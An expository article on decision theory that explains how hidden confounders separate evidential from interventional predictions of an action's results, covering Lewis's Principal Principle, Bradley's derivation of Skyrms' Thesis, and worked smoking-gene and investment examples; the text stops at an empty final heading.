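# Predicting the consequences of one's own actions when hidden factors influence the choice

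## Two ways to suppose that one acts

An agent deciding whether to do something needs to predict what would happen if it did. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy, economics and statistics, treats this prediction as a probability for each possible outcome of the action. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then compares the totals.

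These probabilities are hard to get right when something the agent cannot observe influences both its choice and the outcome. Suppose that a certain gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to develop lung cancer. Smokers will then get lung cancer more often than other people, even if smoking does not cause it. The gene is a hidden factor, which statisticians call a confounder. A woman who wonders what would happen if she took up smoking could estimate her risk from the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. She could also ignore the correlation, because smoking cannot give her a gene she was born without. These are two ways of supposing that one acts, and stating the difference between them precisely requires two kinds of probability.

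### Credence and chance

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition X, written P(X). A chance is an objective probability, which does not depend on what anyone believes. The philosopher David Lewis defended the use of both in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. For example, a tritium atom has some chance of decaying within the year, and a physicist can have credences about what that chance is.

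The chance of an event can change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and tosses a coin at every fork to decide which way to turn. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% when she enters, 26% half an hour later, after she has strayed into a bad region, and 78% at a quarter to twelve, after some luck. Once she reaches the centre, the chance is 100% from then on.

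A conditional chance, written ch(X|A), is the chance of X given A at a particular time. The chance of a shark attack given that one swims after dark might be 0.01%, even on an evening when nobody swims. An agent weighing an action would most like to know the chance of each possible outcome given that action.

Lewis starts with simple cases to explain how credence should respond to chance. If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 50%. It should stay at 50% even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided that you remain sure about the chance, because past tosses are evidence about the next toss only through what they indicate about the chance. If you are unsure about the chance, your credence in heads should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. Lewis's example is someone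 with credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, credence 22% that it is 35%, and credence 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, which is 62%.

Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle. For a reasonable initial credence function P,

P(X | the chance of X is x, and E) = x,

where E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in X only through credence about the chance of X. The 86 heads are admissible; a witness's report of how the toss came out is not.

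The restriction to admissible evidence causes trouble, and Bradley (2016), in *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, replaces Lewis's rule with a conditional one that does without it. Let Ch_A be a chance hypothesis, meaning a full statement of the conditional chances given the action A. Bradley's rule is

P(X | A, Ch_A) = ch(X|A).

Given that A is true and that the hypothesis Ch_A is correct, credence in X should equal the conditional chance of X given A according to that hypothesis. A medical example in Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life* shows the advantage of this rule. A patient has a 95% chance of surviving an operation, but only a 50% chance given that she is disposed to an allergic reaction to one of the drugs. Her credence in survival given the allergy should obviously be 50%. Lewis's rule would give 95% if the allergy counted as admissible evidence, as it seems to by Lewis's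 own description of admissibility. The conditional rule gives 50%. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the conditional form by comparing chance to a human expert. Trusting an expert means adopting the opinions she holds conditional on whatever you know that she may not.

Bradley takes the comparison more literally than Lewis would. For Lewis, a chance is a propensity, a tendency of the physical set-up. Bradley objects that propensities run only from cause to effect. A thrown stone has a propensity to shatter a window, but a shattered window has no propensity to have had a stone thrown at it. Yet the conditional chance is equally well defined in both directions. He therefore treats chances as the judgements of an ideal reasoner who knows all the facts about propensities and frequencies but not how the events in question turn out.

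An agent is usually unsure which chance hypothesis is true, sometimes because of a hidden factor. Suppose the chance of lung cancer given smoking is higher for people with the gene than for people without it. A woman who does not know whether she has the gene must then divide her credence between two chance hypotheses. Her prediction depends on how she divides it and on whether she should change that division when she supposes that she smokes.

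### Learning that someone smokes, and making someone smoke

To suppose that A is true is to work out what to believe assuming A, while changing as little else as possible. Bradley distinguishes two ways of doing this. In evidential supposition, one reasons as if one had just learned A, which gives X the ordinary conditional probability P(X|A). In interventional supposition, one imagines that an outside intervention brought A about and leaves one's beliefs about the causes of A unchanged. The resulting probability of X is written P_A(X).

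He illustrates the difference with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The gene has arrows to smoking and lung cancer, which each have an arrow to breathing difficulties. No arrow joins smoking to lung cancer, so in this imagined world smoking does not cause the disease.

Suppose first that you learn that a stranger smokes. Carriers of the gene are more likely to smoke than other people, so the gene is more common among smokers than in the general population. Learning that he smokes should therefore raise your credence that he has the gene and, because the gene also causes lung cancer, your credence that he will develop the disease. You are reasoning from smoking back to its cause, the gene, and then forward to the gene's other effect, cancer, so the inference holds even if smoking itself is harmless.

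Now suppose that an experimenter picks people at random and makes them smoke. Carriers will be no more common among them than in the whole population, so the fact that one of these people smokes is no evidence that he carries the gene. Your credence that he will develop lung cancer should not change. The intervention has in effect removed the arrow from the gene to smoking. The other arrows remain, so his risk of breathing difficulties still goes up, but by less than the stranger's, because the stranger's smoking is also evidence that he carries the gene.

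Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to make causal graphs a standard tool, writes do(a) for setting an action to a by intervention, as opposed to observing that it took the value a. In the graph just described, P(cancer | smoking) is greater than P(cancer) because of the hidden gene, whereas P(cancer | do(smoking)) equals P(cancer). If smoking also caused cancer, P(cancer | do(smoking)) would exceed P(cancer) too, but only by as much as smoking itself contributes. If neither the gene nor anything else that affected cancer influenced smoking, observing and intervening would give the same probability.

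Bradley's example of an intervention from outside the graph is a freely made choice. The lot that the experimenter draws clearly comes from outside, but the smoker's decision may not, because the graph has an arrow from her genes to what she does.

Interventional supposition is easy to confuse with counterfactual supposition, in which one supposes something contrary to fact. In both, one keeps well-entrenched beliefs about how the world works and gives up other beliefs to make room for the supposition. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses a historical example to contrast this sort of reasoning with the evidential sort. If we suppose that Nazi Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, we still know that Hitler never used any, so we infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we ask what would have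 happened had Germany acquired them, we conclude that he would probably have used them.

Bradley distinguishes interventional from counterfactual supposition by pointing out that someone deliberating about an action need not believe that she will refrain from it. A lecturer who is considering cancelling her classes asks what would happen if she did. She asks because she has not decided, so she suspends belief about whether she will teach rather than presuming that she will.

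Nor does every counterfactual supposition involve an intervention. A man with lung cancer can imagine not having developed it without imagining that a doctor prevented it. He may reasonably conclude that he would then probably not have had the gene. He has reasoned from an effect back to its cause, which interventional supposition forbids. A deliberating agent therefore needs only to keep its beliefs about the causes of A fixed, and does not need to assume that A is false.

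### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two main theories of rational choice differ over which supposition to use. Bradley illustrates the dispute with one of its earliest examples, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In it, you do not know whether your father is Professor S or Mr T. If he is Professor S, you have inherited a disease and will die young, but if he is Mr T, you will live long. People with the disease tend to choose academic careers. You must choose between becoming an academic and becoming an athlete. You would enjoy the academic life more whether or not you are ill, though you care far more about living long. Your choice cannot affect whether you have the disease.

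Both theories tell you to maximise expected value, and they differ over the probabilities. Evidential decision theorists use P(X|A), the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act. Causal decision theorists use a probability meant to capture what the act would bring about, and interventional supposition, P_A(X), is one way to supply it. To compare them, suppose that the academic life is worth b more to you than the athletic one, that a long life is worth L more than a short one, and that these values simply add. On the evidential calculation the athletic career comes out ahead whenever

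L × [P(short life | academic) − P(short life | athlete)] > b.

A strong enough correlation, or a large enough L, will satisfy this condition. In the causal calculation, the probability of a short life is the same for both careers because your choice does not affect the disease. The term with L therefore disappears, and the academic career is better by b.

In this example the causal answer looks clearly right. Giving up the career you prefer would spare you bad news but would not lengthen your life. Causal decision theorists generalise from such cases. They hold that a rational agent tries to bring about good outcomes, and that an act that is merely evidence of a good outcome does not help bring it about.

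The evidential theory has more in its favour than Nozick's example suggests. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that it needs no concept of causation, which many philosophers have found obscure, and that it never recommends an act less desirable than an available alternative. Its best-known supporting case is Newcomb's problem. A demon who is very good at predicting choices has put £1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box containing £1,000. If you are 95% confident in her prediction, the evidential value of taking one box is £950,000 and that of taking both is £51,000. People who take one box nearly always leave rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the demon fixed the contents of the closed box yesterday, that taking both boxes always yields £1,000 more than taking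 one, and that the rich were offered better options. Philosophers have not settled the dispute after more than fifty years, and Bradley declines to say whether such cases refute the evidential theory.

He does narrow the disagreement. Both camps, he argues, should accept that an agent who knows the conditional chances, and whose acts can each end only well or badly, should choose the act that gives the good ending the higher conditional chance. Given that one should maximise expected value, it follows that for such an agent the two suppositions agree:

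P_A(X) = P(X|A) = ch(X|A).

In Nozick's case, you either have the disease or do not by the time you choose a career. Your chance of a long life is low if you have it and high if you do not, whichever career you choose. Whether the career makes a difference to that chance depends, however, on what one means by chance. If chances were frequencies in a population, they would reflect the correlation between career and early death, and a causal decision theorist would have good reason to reject Bradley's principle.

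The correlation affects your prediction only because you are uncertain which chance hypothesis is true. Under evidential supposition, choosing the academic career raises your credence in the hypothesis on which you die young. Under interventional supposition, your credence stays what it was before you began to deliberate. Brian Skyrms turned the second policy into a general formula for predicting the results of an action, now known as Skyrms' Thesis.

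## Skyrms' Thesis and the conditions it rests on

Brian Skyrms proposed the formula in his book *Causal Necessity* (1980) and again in an article of 1981. He meant it for conditionals such as "if I were to toss this coin, it would land heads". Write A → X for "if A were done, X would follow", and let Σ stand for a sum over the chance hypotheses. Skyrms' Thesis is then

P(A → X) = Σ ch(X|A) × P(Ch_A).

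Your credence that X would follow from A should be an average of the possible chances of X given A, weighted by your credence in each chance hypothesis. The chances are those just before the action.

Bradley illustrates the thesis with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. You think the three possibilities equally likely. The chance of heads given a toss is 1/2 if the coin is fair, 1 if it has two heads and 0 if it has two tails, so your credence that it would land heads if you tossed it should be

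1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 1/2.

You would get the same number for a coin you knew to be fair. The formula combines your uncertainty about which coin you have with the uncertainty of the toss.

Skyrms took the chances to be propensities, and he called the resulting number the conditional's "Basic Assertability Value" rather than its probability. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, explains that results proved by Lewis and others had convinced Skyrms that conditionals are neither true nor false. If so, a conditional has no probability of being true. An agent predicting the results of its own actions can largely ignore this difficulty. It needs a value for P_A(X), the probability of X on the interventional supposition that it does A, and it can have one whatever conditionals mean.

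### Deriving the formula

Bradley's derivation, in a draft dated April 2016, begins with P_A(X) and introduces conditionals only at the last step, so a reader who shares Skyrms' doubts can accept every earlier step. Bradley places only three conditions on supposition in general: beliefs under a supposition must obey the laws of probability, they must include certainty that the supposition is true, so that P_A(A) = 1, and supposing something trivially true must leave one's credences unchanged.

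To this he adds a principle about chance, which he calls Rigidity of Chances:

P_A(X | A, Ch_A) = P(X | A, Ch_A).

Your credence in X, conditional on the action A and a chance hypothesis, is the same under the supposition of A as it was before. This is trivial for evidential supposition, because conditioning on A a second time changes nothing. It is a substantial claim for interventional supposition, and it does not hold for probabilities conditional on A alone. In the smoking gene example, if smoking also contributes to lung cancer, the probability of cancer given smoking is lower under the interventional supposition than it was before, because supposing an intervention provides no evidence of the gene.

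Adding a chance hypothesis removes the discrepancy. Suppose your chance of lung cancer, given that you smoke twenty cigarettes a day for ten years, is 60%. That conditional chance is the same whether or not you ever smoke. Taking up smoking would change your chance of getting cancer, but not the conditional chance, because the hypothesis already includes whatever smoking contributes.

Bradley treats Rigidity as a test that anything must pass to play the role of chance in deliberation. He does not think passing is enough to make something a chance, since propositions of the form "God ordains that X" also pass. Rigidity therefore limits which interpretations of chance will serve the argument. Someone who thinks of chances as frequencies in a population cannot simply assume that these satisfy Rigidity.

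Rigidity and the rule connecting credence with conditional chance, P(X | A, Ch_A) = ch(X|A), together yield what Bradley calls the Principal Suppositional Principle:

P_A(X | Ch_A) = P_A(X | A, Ch_A) = P(X | A, Ch_A) = ch(X|A).

A is already certain under the supposition, so adding it to the condition changes nothing. Rigidity then lets us drop the subscript, and the rule about chance gives the value. If you suppose that you smoke and take it as given that the chance of cancer given smoking is 60%, your credence that you will develop cancer should be 60%.

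You do not usually know which chance hypothesis is true. As long as the hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility, the law of total probability lets you average over them:

P_A(X) = Σ ch(X|A) × P_A(Ch_A).

This equation holds for both kinds of supposition. Its weights are your credences in the chance hypotheses under the supposition that you do A, which may differ from your present credences, the weights used in Skyrms' Thesis.

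Under evidential supposition they often do differ. To suppose A evidentially is to condition on it, which turns the equation into

P(X|A) = Σ ch(X|A) × P(Ch_A|A).

For interventional supposition Bradley needs one more assumption, Chance Independence:

P_A(Ch_A) = P(Ch_A).

Supposing that you do A must leave your credence in every chance hypothesis unchanged. If that is right, you can use your present credences as the weights, and the general equation becomes

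P_A(X) = Σ ch(X|A) × P(Ch_A).

The right-hand side is Skyrms' formula, the expected-chance prediction. Chance Independence is the only assumption in the derivation about how confident you should be in the different chance hypotheses. Bradley finds it attractive but thinks it can fail if the intervention is correlated with factors that determine the chances.

One of his examples shows how far apart the two predictions can be. Jim is a canny investor who very rarely loses money. He is considering an investment in ostrich-farming futures, and you believe that the market for them is a bubble. Suppose, to put figures on the example, that you are 70% confident that the investment has no chance of making money, 20% confident that it has an even chance, and 10% confident that it is certain to make money. The expected-chance prediction is

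0 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.10 = 20%.

Suppose also that Jim knows the market better than you do. You think there is a 1% probability that he invests if the futures have no chance of making money, 10% if they have an even chance, and 90% if they are certain to. If you learned that he had invested, your credence that the futures are certain to make money would rise from 10% to about 77%, by Bayes' theorem. The evidential prediction, P(he makes money | he invests), is about 85%. Both calculations use the same three chances and differ only in the weights.

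### From suppositions to conditionals

The last step turns this into a claim about conditionals. Bradley uses a principle that philosophers trace to a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey and call the Ramsey Test. To decide how confident to be in "if A, then X", you suppose A and see how confident you are in X:

P(A → X) = P_A(X).

Different conditionals call for different suppositions. For "if Jim invests in ostrich futures, he will make money", you suppose that he does in fact invest. Since Jim rarely makes a mistake, you infer that the market probably isn't in a bubble after all. For "if Jim were to invest in ostrich futures, he would lose money", you suppose interventionally that he invests, without changing your view of the market. You can reasonably assert both sentences, although they seem to contradict each other.

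If the supposition is evidential, the Ramsey Test yields Adams' Thesis, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, on which credence in "if A, then X" equals P(X|A). If the supposition is interventional and Chance Independence holds, the test yields Skyrms' Thesis. Some philosophers have tried to extend Adams' Thesis to conditionals with "were" and "would". Bradley takes Jim's case to be a counterexample to this extension, because the probability that Jim makes money given that he invests is high, but the credibility of "if Jim were to invest, he would make money" is low.

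This step assumes more than an agent needs to make a prediction. In the draft, Bradley treats conditionals as true-or-false propositions that belong to the same collection as ordinary facts and statements about chance. The proofs that worried Skyrms are arguments against that assumption.

*Probabilities of Counterfactuals* uses the ostrich futures example again but defends a different formula. Bradley replaces the chances just before the action with the conditional credences of an imaginary expert who reasons faultlessly and knows, at each moment, everything that can be known by then. In his examples, the two formulas agree until the outcome is known. After that they can give different probabilities, because the expert has learned the outcome.

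### Dependency hypotheses and imaging

Causal decision theorists had been using similar formulas for years, generally without listing Chance Independence as an assumption. Lewis's version relies on what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things that the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what the agent does now. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and the agent cannot affect which one it is. The corresponding prediction is

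P_A(X) = Σ P(K) × P(X | A, K).

The agent treats A as evidence only within each dependency hypothesis K. It weights the hypotheses by P(K), whereas an evidential reasoner would use P(K|A), so any evidence A gives about which hypothesis is true does not affect the prediction.

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses, that the closed box contains the million and that it is empty. Suppose you believe the demon's prediction is 95% likely to be right whichever choice you make, and you are 90% confident you will take both boxes. Your credence that the closed box is empty is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. On Lewis's formula, that is also the probability that you would get nothing by taking only the closed box, whereas the evidential probability is 5%.

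As Schwarz (2018) explains in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, Skyrms' formula becomes a case of Lewis's if the chance hypotheses serve as the dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis K is a group of all the possible worlds that agree about the relevant chances. By the rule connecting credence with conditional chance, P(X | A, K) equals the chance of X given A according to K, so either quantity can replace the other.

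The version with credences also applies where there may be no chances. Schwarz doubts that physics assigns any chance to Christopher Marlowe's having written *Hamlet* given that Shakespeare did not, because the supposition is not specific enough. But someone can still have a credence about this, conditional on a K, and use it in the formula.

Both formulas are also instances of a general method called imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976. It uses possible worlds, the complete ways that things might be. In its original form, the probability of each world where A is false moves to the single most similar world where A is true. This implies that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Schwarz objects with the example of a coin in his pocket that he did not toss. Even someone who knew the entire physical state of the universe and all its laws could not tell which way it would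 have landed.

Peter Gärdenfors removed the problem in 1982 by allowing a world's probability to be divided among several worlds in which A is true. Let P(w) be your credence that w is the actual world, and let i_w(X|A) be the share of w's probability that goes to worlds where X is true. Then

P_A(X) = Σ P(w) × i_w(X|A),

where the sum is now over worlds. If the shares are the conditional chances that hold in w, this is Skyrms' formula. If they are your credences given A and the dependency hypothesis that holds in w, it is Lewis's.

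In the coin example, half the probability of a world where you hold the fair coin without tossing it moves to worlds where you toss it and it lands heads, and the other half moves to worlds where it lands tails. All the probability of a world where you hold the two-headed coin moves to worlds where that coin lands heads. Your resulting credence in heads is 50%, as before.

Imaging also clarifies what Chance Independence does. When you condition on A, you discard every world in which A is false and scale up the others in proportion. Chance hypotheses on which A was likely lose less of their probability than hypotheses on which it was unlikely, so they gain weight. In the ostrich example, Jim does not invest in nearly all of the worlds where the futures are worthless, so conditioning on his investing removes those worlds. Imaging instead moves their probability to worlds in which Jim invests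 and the futures are still worthless. If each world's probability moves only to worlds with the same conditional chances, every chance hypothesis keeps its probability, and Chance Independence holds automatically.

Whether worlds do so depends on how one specifies the method. Schwarz describes a common approach in which the relevant worlds share the actual past until shortly before A, depart from it just enough for A to happen, and then follow the usual laws. Your genes and the state of the market belong to that past, so they stay the same. A theorist who builds this into the definition of supposition gets Chance Independence without further argument. Bradley leaves the definition open and states the condition separately, so one can ask when the condition holds.

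### Lewis and Sobel

Lewis thought these formulations were nearly interchangeable. In 1981 he wrote that causal decision theorists differ "mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), Rabinowicz recounts how he challenged this as a young philosopher by comparing Lewis's theory with Jordan Howard Sobel's. Lewis replied, conceding some of the criticisms and rejecting others, but never answered Rabinowicz's longer response.

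Sobel's theory uses conditional chances directly. For every world v, a tendency function gives the chance, in v, of each way things might go if the agent did A. The agent averages these chances using its credences about which world is actual. To turn this into Lewis's formula, one groups worlds with the same tendencies and treats each group as a dependency hypothesis. One must also assume that, in each group, the chance of an outcome given A equals the agent's credence in that outcome conditional on A and on being in that group.

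That assumption plays the same role as the rule connecting credence with conditional chance in Bradley's derivation, and Sobel would not accept it for every agent. Rabinowicz describes someone who is certain that an act has a chance of exactly 1/2 of producing some good outcome, but who has a hunch that it will, so that his credence in the outcome, given the act, is, say, 70%. Lewis's formula uses the 70% and Sobel's uses the 50%, so the act can be the best available according to Lewis but not according to Sobel.

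Lewis regarded such cases as marginal, since they require an agent who believes he has foreknowledge of a chance event. Rabinowicz answered that Lewis could not dismiss them as irrational, because Lewis also held that decision theory should advise people based on the beliefs they have, reasonable or not. According to Schwarz, Skyrms narrowed his formula in 1984 to credences that incorporate no information about the world. Bradley's derivation requires at least that the agent have no information about the outcome beyond what the chances reflect.

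Lewis's formula uses P(X | A, K), which on the usual definition has no value if the agent is certain that A and K are not both true. Lewis therefore assumed that the agent is never absolutely certain of this for any K it takes seriously. Sobel's tendencies, however, can exist even for acts the agent is sure it will not perform.

The rule about chance in Bradley's derivation has the same limitation as Lewis's formula. An agent that is certain it will not do A can still calculate Σ ch(X|A) × P(Ch_A), since neither factor requires A to have positive probability. But the derivation gives the agent no reason to trust the result unless it adopts a definition of conditional probability that allows conditions with probability zero.

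### Support from a rule of choice

In the 2016 draft, the Principal Suppositional Principle rests on Rigidity and on the rule connecting credence with conditional chance. In *Chance as a Guide to Life* (2025), Bradley gives a different argument for the principle, based on a rule about action called Choice from Chance: an agent who knows the conditional chances should choose the act more likely to end well.

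Bradley defends the rule with two claims. The first is that a higher chance of a good outcome is better than a lower one. The second is that if the conditional chance of an outcome given an act is, say, 30%, then performing the act brings it about that the outcome has a 30% chance. A causal decision theorist could deny the second claim on some interpretations of chance, but Bradley argues that this would be a reason to give up those interpretations. Economists and decision theorists who study choice under known risks take the rule for granted.

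The proof in *Chance as a Guide to Life* combines Choice from Chance with the requirement to maximise expected value. Suppose you know the chances, and let E and F be any two events. Bradley first shows that P_A must rank E and F in the same order as the conditional chances given A. He introduces another act, A*, for which the chance of F lies between ch(E|A) and ch(F|A), and varies the payoffs of the two acts.

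- Let A pay a prize if E happens, and let A* pay the same prize if F happens. If you maximise expected value, you will rank A at least as high as A* exactly when P_A(E) ≥ P_A*(F). If you follow Choice from Chance, you will do so exactly when ch(E|A) ≥ ch(F|A*). You cannot obey both requirements unless these comparisons always agree.
- Now let both acts pay the prize if F happens. By the same reasoning, P_A(F) ≥ P_A*(F) exactly when ch(F|A) ≥ ch(F|A*).

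If E has the higher chance given A, then ch(E|A) ≥ ch(F|A*) ≥ ch(F|A), so P_A(E) ≥ P_A*(F) ≥ P_A(F). If F has the higher chance, the inequalities reverse. Your credences under the supposition of A therefore rank events in the same order as their chances given A.

Two sets of probabilities can rank events in the same order and still differ in their values. To rule this out, Bradley assumes that possibilities can always be divided more finely, as an interval of possible rainfall can be divided into narrower intervals. Ethan Bolker's theorem implies that, under this assumption, knowing which events have a probability of one half is enough to determine the whole probability function. The ranking determines which events those are, so P_A(X) must equal ch(X|A) for every X. Bradley also changes the prizes during the proof, and assumes that your credences stay the same when he does.

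Conversely, if you maximise expected value and accept the Principal Suppositional Principle, you are committed to Choice from Chance. Bradley leaves open whether there are good reasons for the principle that have nothing to do with choice. But given the proof, anyone who rejects the principle must either give up maximising expected value or accept that it is sometimes right to choose a lower known chance of the better outcome.

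### Why uncertainty about the chances matters

The later version of the principle covers only an agent who knows the conditional chances. Bradley shows that supposing the act cannot change what that agent knows about them. Chance Independence therefore holds whenever the agent is certain of one chance hypothesis. For example, a surgeon who knows a patient's chances of survival given an operation can use them to work out what would happen if she operated, without asking whether operating would change those chances.

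Bradley calls the resulting agreement between the evidential and interventional predictions Reconciliation. In the ostrich example, if you already knew the chance that the investment makes money, you would learn nothing about the market from Jim's decision. *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* makes the same point with the imaginary expert. She knows the state of the market before Jim decides, so she learns nothing new about it from his decision. Her credence that he makes money given that he invests is the same as her credence that he would make money if he were to invest.

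Someone who knows less than the expert can treat Jim's decision as a clue to what she knows. By subtracting Skyrms' formula from the formula for P(X|A), one can see how much difference this makes:

P(X|A) − Σ ch(X|A) × P(Ch_A) = Σ ch(X|A) × [P(Ch_A|A) − P(Ch_A)].

The term in square brackets is how much learning A would change your credence in a chance hypothesis. For Jim, these changes together account for the 65 percentage points between 20% and 85%. Every term in brackets is zero if you are certain of one hypothesis or think A equally likely on every hypothesis. If all the hypotheses give X the same chance given A, the changes cancel out, because the changes in your credences must sum to zero.

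Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take these changes into account when choosing. The evidential theorist weights the chance hypotheses by P(Ch_A|A), while a causal theorist such as Skyrms weights them by P(Ch_A).

Skyrms' reason is that a conditional chance is a causal feature that the situation has whichever act the agent chooses. Bradley's rule of choice cannot settle the matter because it fixes the weights only when one hypothesis is certain.

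A hidden factor can therefore create a gap between the two predictions only if it changes both the probability that the agent does A and the probability of X given that the agent does A.

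## How a hidden factor changes the predicted outcome

In Bradley's version of the smoking gene example, smoking also contributes to lung cancer. A woman deciding whether to smoke therefore has to predict how much smoking would raise her risk, and the gene can distort her prediction. Bradley gives no figures for how the gene affects smoking and cancer, so the following ones are illustrative.

Suppose that 30% of people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Smoking adds ten percentage points to anyone's chance of cancer, and the gene adds forty. A typical group of 1,000 people would look like this:

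| Group | People | Chance of cancer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who smoke | 240 | 60% | 144 |
| Carriers who do not smoke | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Non-carriers who smoke | 140 | 20% | 28 |
| Non-carriers who do not smoke | 560 | 10% | 56 |

The woman knows all of this, but not whether she has the gene. She has no reason to think she is unusual, so her credences about herself match these proportions.

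Her evidential predictions are the cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers. Of the 380 smokers, 172 develop cancer, so P(cancer | smoking) is 45.3%. Of the 620 non-smokers, 86 do, so P(cancer | not smoking) is 13.9%. Judging by these numbers, smoking would raise her risk by 31 percentage points.

For the expected-chance predictions, she keeps her credence that she has the gene at 30% in both cases:

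- if she smokes: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 32%
- if she does not: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 22%

The difference is now ten points, which is what smoking contributes. These are also the expected rates if all 1,000 people smoked or if none did.

The other 21 points come from the gene. About 63% of smokers carry it, compared with fewer than 10% of non-smokers, a difference of 53.5 points. The gene adds 40 points to the chance of cancer, so it accounts for 0.535 × 40, or about 21, of the 31 points.

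The evidential prediction is still right for some questions. An insurer who knows only that a customer smokes should expect a 45% risk of cancer. But the woman is asking how her own risk depends on what she does, and smoking would not change her genes.

The difference can affect her decision. Suppose that avoiding cancer is worth 100 to her and the pleasure of smoking is worth 20. The evidential calculation subtracts 31 for the higher probability of cancer if she smokes, so she should not smoke. The causal calculation subtracts only 10, so she should. The two theories lead to opposite choices whenever the pleasure is worth between 10 and 31.

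### A formula for the gap

The gap between the two predictions depends on how strongly the hidden factor influences the action and how strongly it influences the outcome. A formula for the gap in terms of these two strengths follows from Bradley's assumptions in a few steps, though he does not derive it.

Let K be the hidden factor, and let k stand for any of its possible values, such as having the gene or not having it. Assume that K determines which chance hypothesis is true, and write ch_k(X|A) for the chance of X given A when K has the value k. The evidential prediction is then

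P(X|A) = Σ ch_k(X|A) × P(k|A).

By Bayes' theorem, P(k|A) = P(A|k) × P(k) / P(A). Substituting this gives

P(X|A) = Σ ch_k(X|A) × P(A|k) × P(k) / P(A).

The sum is now an average over the values of K, weighted by the agent's present credences P(k). What it averages is the product of two quantities, the chance of X given A and the probability of A given the hidden factor. Writing E for an average of this kind,

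P(X|A) = E[ch(X|A) × P(A|K)] / P(A).

The expected-chance prediction is E[ch(X|A)], and P(A) is E[P(A|K)]. Subtracting the expected-chance prediction from the evidential one therefore gives

(E[ch(X|A) × P(A|K)] − E[ch(X|A)] × E[P(A|K)]) / P(A).

The top line is the covariance of the two quantities, a standard measure of whether they tend to rise and fall together. So

P(X|A) − E[ch(X|A)] = Cov(ch(X|A), P(A|K)) / P(A).

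When the hidden factor has only two values, the covariance is the product of the probabilities of those values, the difference the factor makes to the chance of X given A, and the difference it makes to the probability of A. For smoking, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.0504. Dividing by the 38% probability of smoking gives 13.3 points, the difference between 45.3% and 32%.

For not smoking, the covariance is −0.0504, because carriers are more likely to smoke. Dividing by 62% gives −8.1 percentage points. The evidential prediction therefore overstates the danger of smoking and understates the danger of not smoking.

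The covariance is positive when the people most likely to act are also those for whom the outcome is most likely. For example, Jim is more likely to invest in ostrich futures when they have a good chance of making money, so the fact that he has invested is evidence that they will.

Because the covariance is divided by P(A), the gap can be large for an action the agent was not expected to take. In Jim's case the covariance is only 0.077, but his probability of investing, on the figures given earlier, was only 12%, so the gap is 65 percentage points. If an agent is almost certain to do A, doing it reveals little about the hidden factor, and the gap for A is close to zero.

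The gap between the two predictions can't be larger than the hidden factor's effect on the chance of the outcome, however strongly the factor influences the choice. Both predictions are averages of the same set of chances, so both lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The gene changes a smoker's chance of cancer by 40 percentage points, so the two predictions can differ by at most 40 points.

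### When the predictions agree

Suppose a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, and the agent is unsure of its value. If the factor has two possible values, the predictions always differ. If it has three or more, they can agree by coincidence.

Suppose 25% of people have no copies of a gene, 50% have one and 25% have two. A smoker's chance of cancer is 20% with no copies, 40% with one and 60% with two. Among people with one copy, 70% smoke, compared with 30% of everyone else.

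Learning that someone smokes then raises your credence that she has exactly one copy from 50% to 70%, and lowers your credence in each of the other possibilities from 25% to 15%. But the evidential prediction is

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 40%,

and the expected-chance prediction is also 40%. Smoking is evidence about the gene, but it counts equally against the most dangerous possibility and the safest one. The covariance is zero even though smoking and the gene are not independent.

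This agreement holds only for one outcome. Suppose smokers with one copy also have a 50% chance of bronchitis, while other smokers have a 10% chance. The evidential prediction for bronchitis is then 38%, and the expected-chance prediction is 30%. So an agent that finds its evidential predictions accurate for one outcome of an action cannot assume they are accurate for the others. If the action and the hidden factor are independent, the two predictions agree for every outcome.

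Independence in this sense is also different from Chance Independence. When Bradley introduces Chance Independence, he calls the chance hypotheses "probabilistically independent" of the action, which suggests that learning of the action would leave your credence in them unchanged. But his equation requires only that your credence stay the same when you suppose the action. In the smoking example, learning that the woman smokes raises your credence that she has the gene from 30% to 63%. If you suppose instead that an experimenter picked her at random and made her smoke, your credence stays at 30%, so Chance Independence holds.

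Bradley gives an example of how the condition can fail. He imagines that the genetic influence on cancer is correlated with smoking, although smoking does not cause it, and concludes that Skyrms' Thesis may then be false. But the ordinary smoking gene example already includes this kind of correlation, which does not affect interventional supposition. Chance Independence fails only if the correlation remains after the intervention.

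It could survive if the experimenter did not choose people at random. Suppose that she recruits volunteers and makes them smoke, and that half of the volunteers turn out to be carriers, because carriers are keener to take part. If you suppose that she makes someone smoke, your credence that this person has the gene should be 50%, and your prediction should be

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 40%.

Skyrms' formula gives 32%, which is too low, and the evidential prediction of 45% is too high. The general equation from Bradley's derivation uses the weights that apply under the supposition and gives the right answer.

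### A treatment that appears to do harm

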